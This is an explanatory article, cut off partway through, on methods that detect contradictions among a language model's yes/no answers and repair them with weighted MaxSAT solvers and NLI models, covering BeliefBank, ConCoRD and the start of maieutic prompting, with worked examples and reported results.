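# Using logical consistency among a language model's beliefs to improve factuality

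## What a language model's beliefs are and how they conflict

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it picks up many facts along the way. Nothing in this training makes its answers to separate questions consistent with each other. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) give a real transcript in which a model answered "yes" when asked whether oxygen is colorless, then "blue" when asked what color oxygen is. It also said that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green.

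Even without knowing any chemistry, a reader can tell that at least two of those three color answers are wrong. A family of methods, mostly from 2021 onwards, tries to use such conflicts to correct a model's answers without looking facts up in an outside source. These methods ask the model about many related statements, search the answers for conflicts, and change the answers that fit worst with the rest. Their developers hope the revised answers will be true more often than the original ones.

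### Beliefs and confidence

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) count a statement X among a model's beliefs if the model replies "yes" when asked whether X is true. The paper uses "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the answer may be wrong. The definition concerns the model's outputs and makes no claim about an inner life. The paper also mentions a stricter definition, which would require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases of X and to statements that follow from X. That is closer to what people usually mean by belief, but it would be awkward here because a model that accepted X and rejected what follows from it would not count as believing X, so there would be no conflict between beliefs to repair.

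Each belief comes with a number from 0 to 1, the model's confidence. *BeliefBank* stores each belief with its confidence, so ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that poodles are dogs. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) get this number by putting the statement after the words "True or False?" and reading off the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. They then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 would give a confidence of 0.75. One can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as its confidence.

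The probability that a model generates an answer can differ from the probability that it says "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the second probability as the model's belief. The paper uses the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but a model is much more likely to say helium. If it judges answers well, its probability of "yes" should still be near 1 for both. Even leading models sometimes generate an answer with high probability and then judge it incorrect.

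A model's confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of the statements to which it gives confidence p are true. Of 100 statements held at 0.8, about 80 should be true. Calibration and consistency are different properties, and a model can have both without being able to tell true statements from false ones. For example, a model that gave 0.5 to every statement and every negation would be consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated because exactly one of each pair is true. Most of the methods let confident beliefs overrule less confident ones, so they depend on calibration that models often lack.

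Whether a model has a single set of beliefs is also debatable. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of possible views of the world, each with some probability, and estimates how strongly the model supports a claim from how stable its answers are across contexts. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise assume that language models have no internally consistent belief state. The operational definition can still be used in that case, but "the model believes X" then means only that the model answers yes when asked about X in a particular way.

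### Kinds of conflict

One or more statements entail another if it must be true whenever they are all true. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Most of the conflicts researchers describe can be defined in terms of these two relations.

A language model's beliefs conflict most plainly when it accepts both a statement and its negation. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answered "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". The paper calls a statement logically integral if the model gives it and its negation opposite truth values, and treats answers that fail this test as unreliable.

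A model can also accept premises and reject what follows from them. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. These answers conflict only when all three are taken together, so a method that compares answers in pairs can miss the conflict.

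A model's explanations can also conflict with its answers. Jung and colleagues read GPT-3's explanations for 100 questions and found that a considerable number did not lead to the answer the model gave. In other cases, the model judged its own explanation false when asked about it as a separate statement.

These examples are from old models, but newer models are also inconsistent. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 groups of five questions, each with a base question and four controlled rewordings. One base question is "Is it true that cats are mammals?", and one rewording asks whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the groups. Some of that gap is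 expected, because each group gives the model five chances to make a mistake. But accuracy also varied with the type of rewording. The model got both the base question and its passive-voice version right 98.7% of the time, but both the base question and its contrapositive, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", only 72.4% of the time. With more computation spent on reasoning, it got all five versions right in 85.4% of the groups, and o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, did so in 96.9%.

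Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Where the original answer was right, the models repeated it under negation in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Among the six open models, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose. That is bad news for any method that tests a belief by asking about its negation, because the test may misfire most often on the answers that the model holds most firmly, all of which were correct in this experiment. (These were open questions and not true-or-false ones, so the result may not carry over in full.)

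Some apparent contradictions are probably misread negations. A question that begins "Is it not correct that" can also lead a model to agree with whoever is asking, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the more neutral "Is it false that" to try to avoid this.

### The common procedure

The methods differ a good deal in detail but share an outline. They start from a target statement, the one whose truth is in question, and then:

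1. Collect or generate claims that bear on the target statement. In *BeliefBank* the researchers supplied these themselves; in most later methods the model writes them.
2. Ask the model about each claim separately, and record the belief and its confidence.
3. Determine how the claims are related, that is, which entail or contradict which.
4. Resolve the conflicts, by finding the assignment of true and false to all the claims that goes least against the confidences and the relations taken together. Usually a solver does this, by treating it as a standard optimization problem called weighted MaxSAT; some methods use probabilistic inference instead.

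In one case from *BeliefBank*, the model believed both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate, which broke a rule that nothing is both. Giving up either belief would have resolved this conflict. The solver gave up "vertebrate" because the model also believed that a pine is a tree, and trees are plants, so giving up "plant" would have broken further rules.

The third step needs a source of relations. Kassner and colleagues took theirs from existing databases of common knowledge and filtered many of them by hand, which limits the method to topics that such databases cover. Mitchell and colleagues instead used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels an ordered pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Order matters because "this is a sparrow" entails "this is a bird", but not the other way round. Hou and colleagues therefore run the NLI model in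 both directions. They treat two claims as equivalent if each entails the other, and as contradictory if the model labels either direction a contradiction. If both directions are neutral, they discard the generated claim.

NLI models are themselves inconsistent. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) examined one that scored about 90% on a standard test. They took groups of three sentences in which, by the model's own labels, the first entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. The first should then contradict the third, but in about 46% of the groups the model did not label the pair a contradiction. Contradiction is also symmetric, yet when two sentences that similar models had labeled contradictory were swapped, the label changed about 60% of the time. Later models may do better, but a method that uses an NLI model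 to find conflicts will still report some that aren't real and miss some that are.

### Measuring consistency and accuracy

A relation that a method enforces is a constraint. It typically has the form "if A is true, then B is true" (or "then B is false"), with a penalty for violating it. Li and colleagues introduced the usual measure of inconsistency, written τ, and Kassner and colleagues adapted it to beliefs:

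τ = violated constraints / applicable constraints

A constraint is applicable if the model believes its condition, and the model violates it if it believes the condition but not the conclusion. The consistency score is 1 − τ, where τ is the fraction of applicable constraints that the model violates.

Suppose a model believes that a sparrow is a bird, has wings and lays eggs, but denies that it has feet or is a fish. The five constraints are that birds have wings, birds lay eggs, birds have feet, birds are not fish, and fish have gills. The fifth does not apply, because the model denies that a sparrow is a fish. The model violates one of the other four, that birds have feet, so τ is 1/4 and the consistency score is 0.75. If the fifth counted as satisfied, the score would be 0.8, and adding more rules about fish would raise it further. Li and colleagues counted only applicable constraints for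 this reason.

The score still depends on the mix of rules. The *BeliefBank* collection has 1,836 rules of the kind "a dog has a tail" and 776 of the kind "a dog is not a bird". A model that answered "yes" to every sentence in them would satisfy all the rules of the first kind and violate all those of the second, for a consistency score of 0.70. A score like this therefore means little unless it is compared with what a trivial strategy would score on the same rules.

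Many of the experiments measure accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of statements the model calls true that are true) and recall (the share of true statements that it calls true). F1 suits collections in which false statements far outnumber true ones, as in *BeliefBank*. A model that always answered "no" there would be right most of the time but have an F1 of zero. The unaided model instead often called false statements true, with recall of about 98% and precision of about 54%, for an F1 of roughly 0.70.

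Researchers often evaluate methods for detecting false statements with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and would stay the same if every confidence were halved.

### Consistency, accuracy and explanation

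True beliefs cannot contradict each other, so if a model's beliefs conflict, at least one of them is false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistent beliefs can still all be false. Making beliefs consistent therefore improves accuracy only if the repair tends to remove the false belief and keep the true one.

Repairing inconsistencies can also replace a correct belief with a false one. In *BeliefBank*, the model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this belief because the model also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Each of these beliefs counted weakly in favor of "cat", and together they outweighed a strong rule against it. Repair can also raise consistency with little effect on accuracy. *Language Models with Rationality* reports that repair raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions, while accuracy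 changed by at most one point.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten leading models produce answers, rationales and examples and then judge their own output. In a medical test, the models that agreed with their own output more often also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This shows that a model can be consistent in its errors, but it does not count directly against the methods above, because agreeing with its own output is not the same as satisfying logical constraints.

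A third aim is to explain how the system actually reached its answer. A model asked to justify an answer can write a plausible explanation that played no part in producing the answer. Kassner and colleagues avoid this by taking the final answer from the repaired network of beliefs, so the network is the reason the overall system gave that answer. A user can therefore trace the answer back to the beliefs behind it. The user still can't see how the language model inside the system arrived at each belief, and Kassner and colleagues make no claim about this.

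### Majority voting is something else

A better-known technique is called "self-consistency". In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model answer the same question many times, typically 40, writing out its reasoning with some randomness in the wording. They then kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

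The vote compares repeated answers to one question, while logical consistency compares answers to different questions. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If Macaw had answered each of the three sparrow questions the same way 40 times, each answer would have won its vote unanimously and the contradiction would have remained. Correcting an error that the model repeats every time requires something outside that question, such as the model's other beliefs.

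Voting also needs answers that can be counted, so Wang and colleagues limit it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggest that it could extend to open-ended text given a way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other, which is roughly what NLI models do in the methods above. The techniques can also work together, since the share of "yes" votes on a claim can serve as the confidence in step 2. Mitchell and colleagues use "self-consistency" in their title to mean logical consistency, while Mancoridis and Hitzig use it to mean a model's agreement with its own earlier output.

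## Correcting a given set of answers with a constraint solver

The simplest methods start from a fixed list of questions. The model answers each one, and a solver then selects which answers to reverse. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) uses logical rules that the researchers collected in advance, while ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) gets the relations between answers from an NLI model. Both resolve conflicts among the answers by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem.

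### Weighted MaxSAT

A weighted MaxSAT problem consists of statements that can each be true or false and clauses that each have a weight. A clause requires at least one of several things to hold. For example, the rule "if a pine is a tree, then it is a plant" becomes the clause "a pine is not a tree, or a pine is a plant". Other if-then rules translate in the same way.

The solver assigns true or false to every statement, looking for the assignment with the lowest cost. *Iterative and Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving* (Morgado, Heras and colleagues) defines the cost of an assignment as the total weight of the clauses it violates. Satisfied and violated weights always add up to the same total, so the lowest-cost assignment also satisfies the most weight. This is why the problem is called MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability".

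Kassner and colleagues treat the model's answers, like the rules, as weighted clauses, so both are on the same scale. If the model answers with confidence 0.9 that a pine is a tree, "a pine is a tree" becomes a clause with weight 0.9, and reversing the answer adds 0.9 to the total weight of violated clauses.

In a made-up example, a model's answers are that a pine is a tree (confidence 0.9), a plant (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.7). There are two rules, each with weight 1.0: trees are plants, and plants are not vertebrates. Each of the three statements can be true or false, so there are eight possible assignments.

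| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Reversed answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| true | true | true | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| false | true | false | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| false | false | true | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| true | false | true | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| false | true | true | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| false | false | false | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| true | false | false | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

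Leaving the answers unchanged gives a penalty of 1.0, because a pine would then be both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "vertebrate" gives a penalty of only 0.7, so the solver does that. Dropping "plant" alone gives a penalty of 1.9, which is 0.9 for reversing that answer and 1.0 for breaking the rule that trees are plants. Dropping "tree" as well avoids breaking that rule, but the total is still 1.8.

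With these numbers, the solver would have dropped "vertebrate" even if the model hadn't been asked whether a pine is a tree, since 0.7 is less than 0.9. But suppose the model had held "vertebrate" at 0.95. Without "tree" in the list, the solver would have dropped "plant", which is true. With "tree" in the list, it would drop "vertebrate", because that still gives up the least total confidence, 0.95. So the solver can keep a true belief over a more confident false one if other beliefs depend on the true one.

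Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, prove a sufficient condition for correcting a wrong answer when each rule links two statements. They assume that the rules are correct and that only one answer is wrong. Their method ignores confidence and chooses the consistent assignment that reverses the fewest answers. This always corrects the error if keeping the wrong answer would require reversing at least two others. For example, suppose a model says that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Keeping "vertebrate" would require reversing both "plant" and "tree", so the method reverses "vertebrate" instead. Without "tree", reversing either "plant" or "vertebrate" would restore consistency, and the method would have to guess. If the wrong answer conflicts with no other answer, the method leaves it unchanged.

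Considering all the answers together is essential here. Gui and Shen also analyze a procedure that saves queries by skipping any question that earlier answers have settled. It asks the questions in random order and never revises an answer. For the same kind of rules, one wrong answer leaves one wrong fact on average, which is no better than having no rules. Kassner and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning the solver on all the original answers whenever new ones arrive.

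The weights also determine whether the solver repairs a conflict. If the rule that plants are not vertebrates had a weight of 0.6, changing nothing would violate the least total weight, and the contradiction would remain. For relations that should never be violated, MaxSAT has "hard" clauses, which every acceptable assignment must satisfy, while "soft" clauses can be violated for a penalty. One such relation is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which Meta's LLaMa-2 70B accepted both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. A hard clause would prevent the solver from keeping both answers, however confident the model was in each.

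Evidence from a different kind of problem suggests that it is risky to skip the solver and ask the language model to reconcile its own answers. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a small scheduling task with six jobs, some fixed rules about their order and some weighted preferences. When the model answered directly, its schedule broke one of the fixed rules. When it instead wrote a program that stated the task as a MaxSAT problem, the solver found the best schedule. However, the solver guarantees only the best solution to the problem it is given, so if the rules or confidences are wrong, that solution can be wrong too.

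### The BeliefBank rules and questions

Kassner and colleagues tested their system on simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, such as "a swallow is a bird". They took many rules from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For example, its entry that dogs have tails became the rule that if X is a dog, then X has a tail. They took more rules from the category trees in ConceptNet and WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. They assumed that two categories directly under the same parent in these trees, such as birds and fish, exclude each other.

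A system could satisfy all of these if-then rules by denying everything. To discourage this, the researchers added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, a cat, or one of the other things with tails." They set the weights of both types of rule using labeled facts about seven other entities.

The papers that use this collection report different sizes for it. Kassner and colleagues report 12,525 labeled facts and 2,612 rules, excluding backward rules. Mitchell and colleagues report 12,636 facts and 4,060 rules. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), which uses the data to train a model, reports 12,636 facts and 2,224 implications. They may have used different versions or subsets.

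More importantly, people labeled only the facts about each animal or plant that no other fact implied, and Kassner and colleagues derived the remaining labels from the rules. They call these derived labels "silver" because rules such as "birds can fly" have exceptions. The solver was enforcing the same rules that had produced much of the answer key, so the experiment tests what a solver can do with very good rules. The gains would probably be smaller with rules of ordinary quality.

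The rules also add knowledge. If the model answers that a swallow is a bird but that it has no wings, the solver can correct the second answer only because someone supplied the rule that birds have wings. So some of the improvement comes from outside the model, even though the system never looks up a fact about swallows.

### What the solver achieved

Kassner and colleagues used a version of Macaw built on Google's T5-large. Macaw's developers had already trained it on about 400,000 question-and-answer pairs, and Kassner's team did not train it further. They asked the questions in ten equal batches and measured F1 and consistency after each one. They also tested "feedback", in which they gave the model some of the stored beliefs before it answered a new question.

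| System | F1, batch 1 | F1, batch 10 | Consistency, batch 1 | Consistency, batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the same entity | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, relevant beliefs | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

By the end, the solver had raised F1 by 16.5 points and consistency by 23.5. The beliefs were already 98.2% consistent after the first of ten batches, but F1 had gained only about 3 points. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell slightly while F1 rose by another 13.5 points. With only a tenth of the questions answered, few rules connect the answers, so a false belief may conflict with one other belief or none. As answers accumulate, it conflicts with more of them.

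The unaided model's errors also suited the method. The model had high recall but low precision, accepting nearly all the true statements but also many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. Correcting it therefore meant changing many "yes" answers to "no", which is what exclusion rules do. The model breaks an exclusion rule only when it accepts two incompatible statements, and the solver can satisfy the rule only by rejecting at least one of them. The true statement usually has more support, because the model also accepts nearly all the other true statements about the same animal.

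Rules such as "a dog has a tail" help this model less, because it already answers "yes" too often. If it accepts that something is a dog but denies that it has a tail, the solver can either reject "dog" or accept "tail", and accepting "tail" adds another "yes". A model with the opposite fault, denying many true things, would seldom break an exclusion rule, so exclusion rules would help it little. A model that makes different errors would therefore probably not gain 16.5 points.

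### How weak rules outvoted a strong one

The solver wrongly reversed the correct belief that a rat is not a cat, which shows a weakness of adding up penalties. Backward rules, which go from a property to a list of animals that have it, contributed to the error. A rat has a tail and catches mice, and the solver can satisfy each rule for these properties by calling the rat a cat. Such a rule is wrong whenever the right animal is missing from its list.

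Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model holds "a rat is not a cat" at 0.9 and that a rule against it being a cat has a weight of 1.0. Reversing the belief then carries a penalty of 1.9. One backward rule with a weight of 0.3 is not enough to outweigh that penalty, but seven of them add up to 2.1, so the solver changes the belief to "a rat is a cat". Adding the weights counts the seven rules as separate evidence, although they may all reflect the same gap in the database. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the number of rules as well as their weights, even after automatic tuning.

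Making the rule against cats a hard clause would prevent this mistake. But the exclusion rules are based on the approximation that neighboring categories never overlap, and the solver could not override a hard clause even when it was wrong.

### Feeding beliefs back to the model

The solver changes what BeliefBank has stored but not how the model answers the next question. Feedback is meant to improve those later answers. Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the question included a reminder that swallows are not fish.

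The system chooses the reminders by using the rules to find the three stored beliefs that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no". If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, "a poodle is a dog" is a good candidate because it would clash strongly with "no". Reminders chosen this way raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81.0 without the solver. Random beliefs about the same animal raised F1 almost as much, to 77.8, but did not change consistency. Beliefs about other animals had little effect on either.

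Kassner and colleagues speculate about why a model could benefit from being reminded of its own earlier answers. A reminder may direct the model's attention to an important fact, or it may clarify what a word means. For example, "a swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird.

Feedback can also spread mistakes. Macaw had correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but it reversed that answer when the prompt included its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal. In one variant, the researchers first collected all of the model's answers, then asked every question again with relevant answers as context. F1 reached only 74.5, even though the context could be drawn from all the other answers, because those answers had not been corrected.

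With the solver in place, feedback added only 0.8 points of F1 by the end. It helped more early on, adding 3.3 points after the second batch, when the solver had fewer connected beliefs to work with. Early human correction also helped in a brief test of the solver. A person corrected all the false beliefs after the first batch, about six on average, and by the last batch F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves.

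### ConCoRD: estimating the relations instead of writing them

ConCoRD, short for "Consistency Correction through Relation Detection", needs no hand-built rules and works in four steps:

1. The language model gives several candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small second model turns each question and candidate answer into a sentence, such as "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan".
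3. An NLI model estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and how probable that relation is.
4. A MaxSAT solver chooses one answer to each question, taking both sets of probabilities into account.

ConCoRD scores each possible combination of answers by multiplying numbers called factors. Each chosen answer contributes a unary factor, which depends on that answer alone. If its probability is p, the factor is

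p / (1 − p)

This is the odds that the answer is right. It equals 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.9, and 99 when p is 0.99. An answer that is not chosen contributes a factor of 1.

Each relation found by the NLI model contributes a pairwise factor to the score. If the NLI model assigns probability c to the relation, the factor is 1 when the chosen answers satisfy the relation and 1 − c when they violate it. For example, if the NLI model assigns 90% probability to a contradiction between two answers, choosing both divides the score by ten. A hard constraint ensures that each question gets exactly one of its candidate answers.

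The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so finding the combination with the highest score is again a weighted MaxSAT problem, with logarithms as weights. This makes very confident answers harder to reverse than in BeliefBank, where the penalty for reversing an answer held at 0.99 is only a tenth larger than for one held at 0.9. In ConCoRD, the penalty is the logarithm of the answer's odds, which is about twice as large at 0.99 as at 0.9.

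Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method by asking a model for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. The model's most likely answer to both questions is Tbilisi, which is right only for Georgia. The following probabilities are invented. For Afghanistan, the model assigns 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul, so their factors are 1.5 and 0.67. For Georgia, it assigns 0.8 to Tbilisi and 0.2 to Batumi, another Georgian city, so their factors are 4 and 0.25. The NLI model assigns a probability of 0.9 that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both countries.

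| Afghanistan | Georgia | Unary factors | Pairwise factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.5 × 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.67 × 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |

If the solver ignored the contradiction, it would choose Tbilisi for both countries, with a score of 6. With the contradiction included, it chooses Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia. It corrects the answer about Afghanistan because the model was more confident about Georgia. Had the model been more confident that Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan, the solver could have kept that error and rejected the correct answer about Georgia.

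The NLI model here takes the place of BeliefBank's rules and, like them, adds outside knowledge. For example, recognizing that the two sentences about Tbilisi contradict each other requires knowing that a city is not normally the capital of two countries.

### Two adjustments

The language model and the NLI model may not be equally reliable. ConCoRD therefore raises the unary factors to the power β and the pairwise factors to the power 1 − β, where β is a trade-off parameter between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the relations have no effect and each question keeps its most probable answer, while at β = 0 only the relations count. In the example above, ConCoRD chooses Kabul as long as β is below about 0.74. Above that, the penalty for contradiction is too weak, and Tbilisi is again the answer to both questions. ConCoRD also discards any relation whose probability falls below a threshold λ. The researchers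 tuned both parameters on separate questions.

Entailments need another adjustment. Suppose a belief entails ten others, each with probability 0.9 according to the NLI model, and the language model accepts eight of the ten and rejects two. Keeping the belief violates two entailments, each of which multiplies the score by 0.1, for a combined factor of 0.01. Rejecting it violates none, because an entailment can be violated only when its premise is true. If the ten other answers stay as they are, the solver keeps the belief only if its own odds exceed 100 to 1, even though the language model accepts eight of its ten consequences. The two violations may also result from mistakes by either the language model or the NLI model.

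The "entailment correction" rewards this agreement. For each entailment, it adds a factor of 1 if both statements are true, √(1 − c) if only one is true, and 1 − c if neither is. In the example, the eight accepted consequences now count in favor of the belief, so keeping it scores much higher than rejecting it. The correction raised F1 on the BeliefBank questions from 0.909 to 0.914 with Macaw-Large, and from 0.886 to 0.931 with the larger Macaw-3B. With one pairing of a visual question-answering model and an NLI model, however, it lowered accuracy from 0.810 to 0.804.

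### Results on the BeliefBank questions

Mitchell and colleagues compared ConCoRD with the unaided model and with a version that used BeliefBank's hand-built rules in place of the NLI model.

| Model | Measure | Unaided | Hand-built rules | ConCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | F1 | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.914 |
| Macaw-Large | Consistency | 0.835 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-3B | F1 | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
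| Macaw-3B | Consistency | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.947 |

The NLI model beat the hand-built rules, which is surprising because those rules had helped to produce the labels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating relations and filtering out doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following a fixed list. For Macaw-Large, the hand-built rules gave higher consistency but lower F1, so here too the more consistent set of beliefs was less accurate.

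The gains in the two papers are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Both use the T5-large version of Macaw, but its F1 on its own is 0.693 in one paper and 0.831 in the other, perhaps because the question wording or the set of facts differs. With the hand-built rules, the two systems reach similar scores of 0.858 and 0.862, which are gains of 16.5 and about 3 points. Much of the difference in gains therefore comes from the difference in baselines.

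Mitchell and colleagues also retuned the system with one type of relation removed at a time. With contradictions alone, Macaw-Large kept most of its gain and scored 0.892. With entailments alone, it scored 0.827, slightly below the unaided model. Macaw-3B instead did better with entailments alone (0.917) than with contradictions alone (0.865). The Macaw-Large results fit the idea that a model that says "yes" too often benefits mainly from ruling answers out, but the Macaw-3B results show that this cannot be the whole explanation.

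The improvements are net of the answers that ConCoRD made worse. On the BeliefBank questions, it reversed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's answers, making 723 right and 277 wrong. In the paper's experiments on images and on general knowledge, about 29% of the changes were also for the worse. A user should therefore be only fairly confident in an answer that ConCoRD has changed.

The solver is fast, taking less than 4 milliseconds per BeliefBank question on average, although one batch was hard enough to need a time limit. Comparing the statements is more work, because each animal or plant has about 150 of them, and comparing every ordered pair would take more than 20,000 judgments by the NLI model.

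### Images and general knowledge

ConCoRD can also handle questions that need more than a yes or no. In ConVQA, a collection of related questions about pictures, a model might be asked what color a horse is and also whether the horse is brown. Mitchell and colleagues took a model's two most likely answers to each of 6,751 questions as candidates. ConCoRD raised accuracy from 0.656 to 0.706 for LXMERT and from 0.784 to 0.804 for ViLT, a stronger model.

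A method that chooses between two candidates fails when both are wrong. If the right candidate had been chosen whenever there was one, LXMERT's accuracy would have been 0.824, so ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain. For ViLT, it achieved about 20%. Some of the failures came from badly converted sentences, and in others the model assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer that it overturned a correct one.

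The third experiment used Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and checked the model's answers for consistency with a source text rather than with its other beliefs. For each question, the researchers took a sentence containing the answer from the source document, added it to the network of statements and fixed it as true. When asked for Australia's first capital, the model preferred Canberra. A sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital after 1901 led ConCoRD to choose Melbourne, another of the model's candidate answers.

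Even with this help, the gain was small. For the T5-large model, F1 rose from 0.314 to 0.328, while always choosing the best of its four candidate answers would have given 0.393. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so these figures are not comparable with those for BeliefBank. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the questions and source sentences were too complex for the NLI models. The NLI model that did best on Natural Questions did worst on BeliefBank.

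Later systems extend this use of outside text. FactReasoner, a 2025 fact-checking system that *FactCorrector* (2026) describes and builds on, splits a long answer into short claims and retrieves passages relevant to each. It then builds a similar network, with one factor for the prior belief in each statement and others for the entailments and contradictions between statements. The retrieved passages, as well as the model's other answers, help determine which claims are kept.

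### Solver-checked answers from newer models

BeliefBank and ConCoRD used small models by current standards. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested a related approach on larger open models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It used 390 short cases, such as a schedule or a set of access rules, each with several linked questions. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the case, contradicted it or did neither.

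In their method, a solver checks after each answer whether all the answers so far can be true together with the facts of the case. If they cannot, the solver identifies a group of conflicting answers, and the model gets a chance to revise them, changing as few earlier answers as possible. The method does not use confidences or weights.

For DeepSeek-R1, the solver-based method raised the share of question sets with no contradictions from 0.56 to 0.94 and accuracy on individual questions from 0.80 to 0.85. Asking the model to reason step by step gave an accuracy of 0.84, and a majority vote over 20 attempts gave 0.86. Voting was one point more accurate than the solver-based method for all five models tested in depth, but it left many more contradictions. With DeepSeek-R1, only 0.63 of the question sets were free of contradictions after voting. Voting also took about 1.8 times as long as the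 solver-based method.

Unlike BeliefBank, this test includes all the facts needed to answer the questions in each case. The solver could therefore compare the answers with premises known to be true, whereas BeliefBank and the question-answering version of ConCoRD without added text have only the model's beliefs and the relations between them.

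## Maieutic prompting: explaining both answers and testing the explanations

BeliefBank and ConCoRD start from a list of questions that someone else has chosen. A user who wants to check a single statement has no such list, and one answer can't conflict with anything. In maieutic prompting, a method by Jung and colleagues, the language model writes related claims itself. It gives reasons why the statement is true and reasons why it is false, and then judges those reasons. A MaxSAT solver picks the answer that best fits the judgments. The method is named after Socrates' practice of questioning people about their beliefs and eliminating the ones that led to contradictions.

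The method responds to a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes an explanation and then bases its answer on it. Of the 100 GPT-3 explanations that Jung and colleagues read, 41% did not lead to the answer. In 33% of cases the model gave a statement and its negation the same answer, and in 35% it contradicted its own explanation. For example, it answered that butterflies do not fly with 3 wings because they have 4, but when asked whether butterflies have 4 wings, it answered no, because they have 2 on each side. Because an answer based on a single explanation can inherit its errors, maieutic prompting instead collects explanations that disagree and uses the conflicts between them.

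### Building the tree

The method builds a maieutic tree, with the target statement at the top and explanations below it:

1. The model explains both answers. The prompt contains six worked examples, then the target statement and an answer, as in "War cannot have a tie? True, because". The model completes the sentence. It writes three explanations for "true" and three for "false", with some randomness so that they differ.
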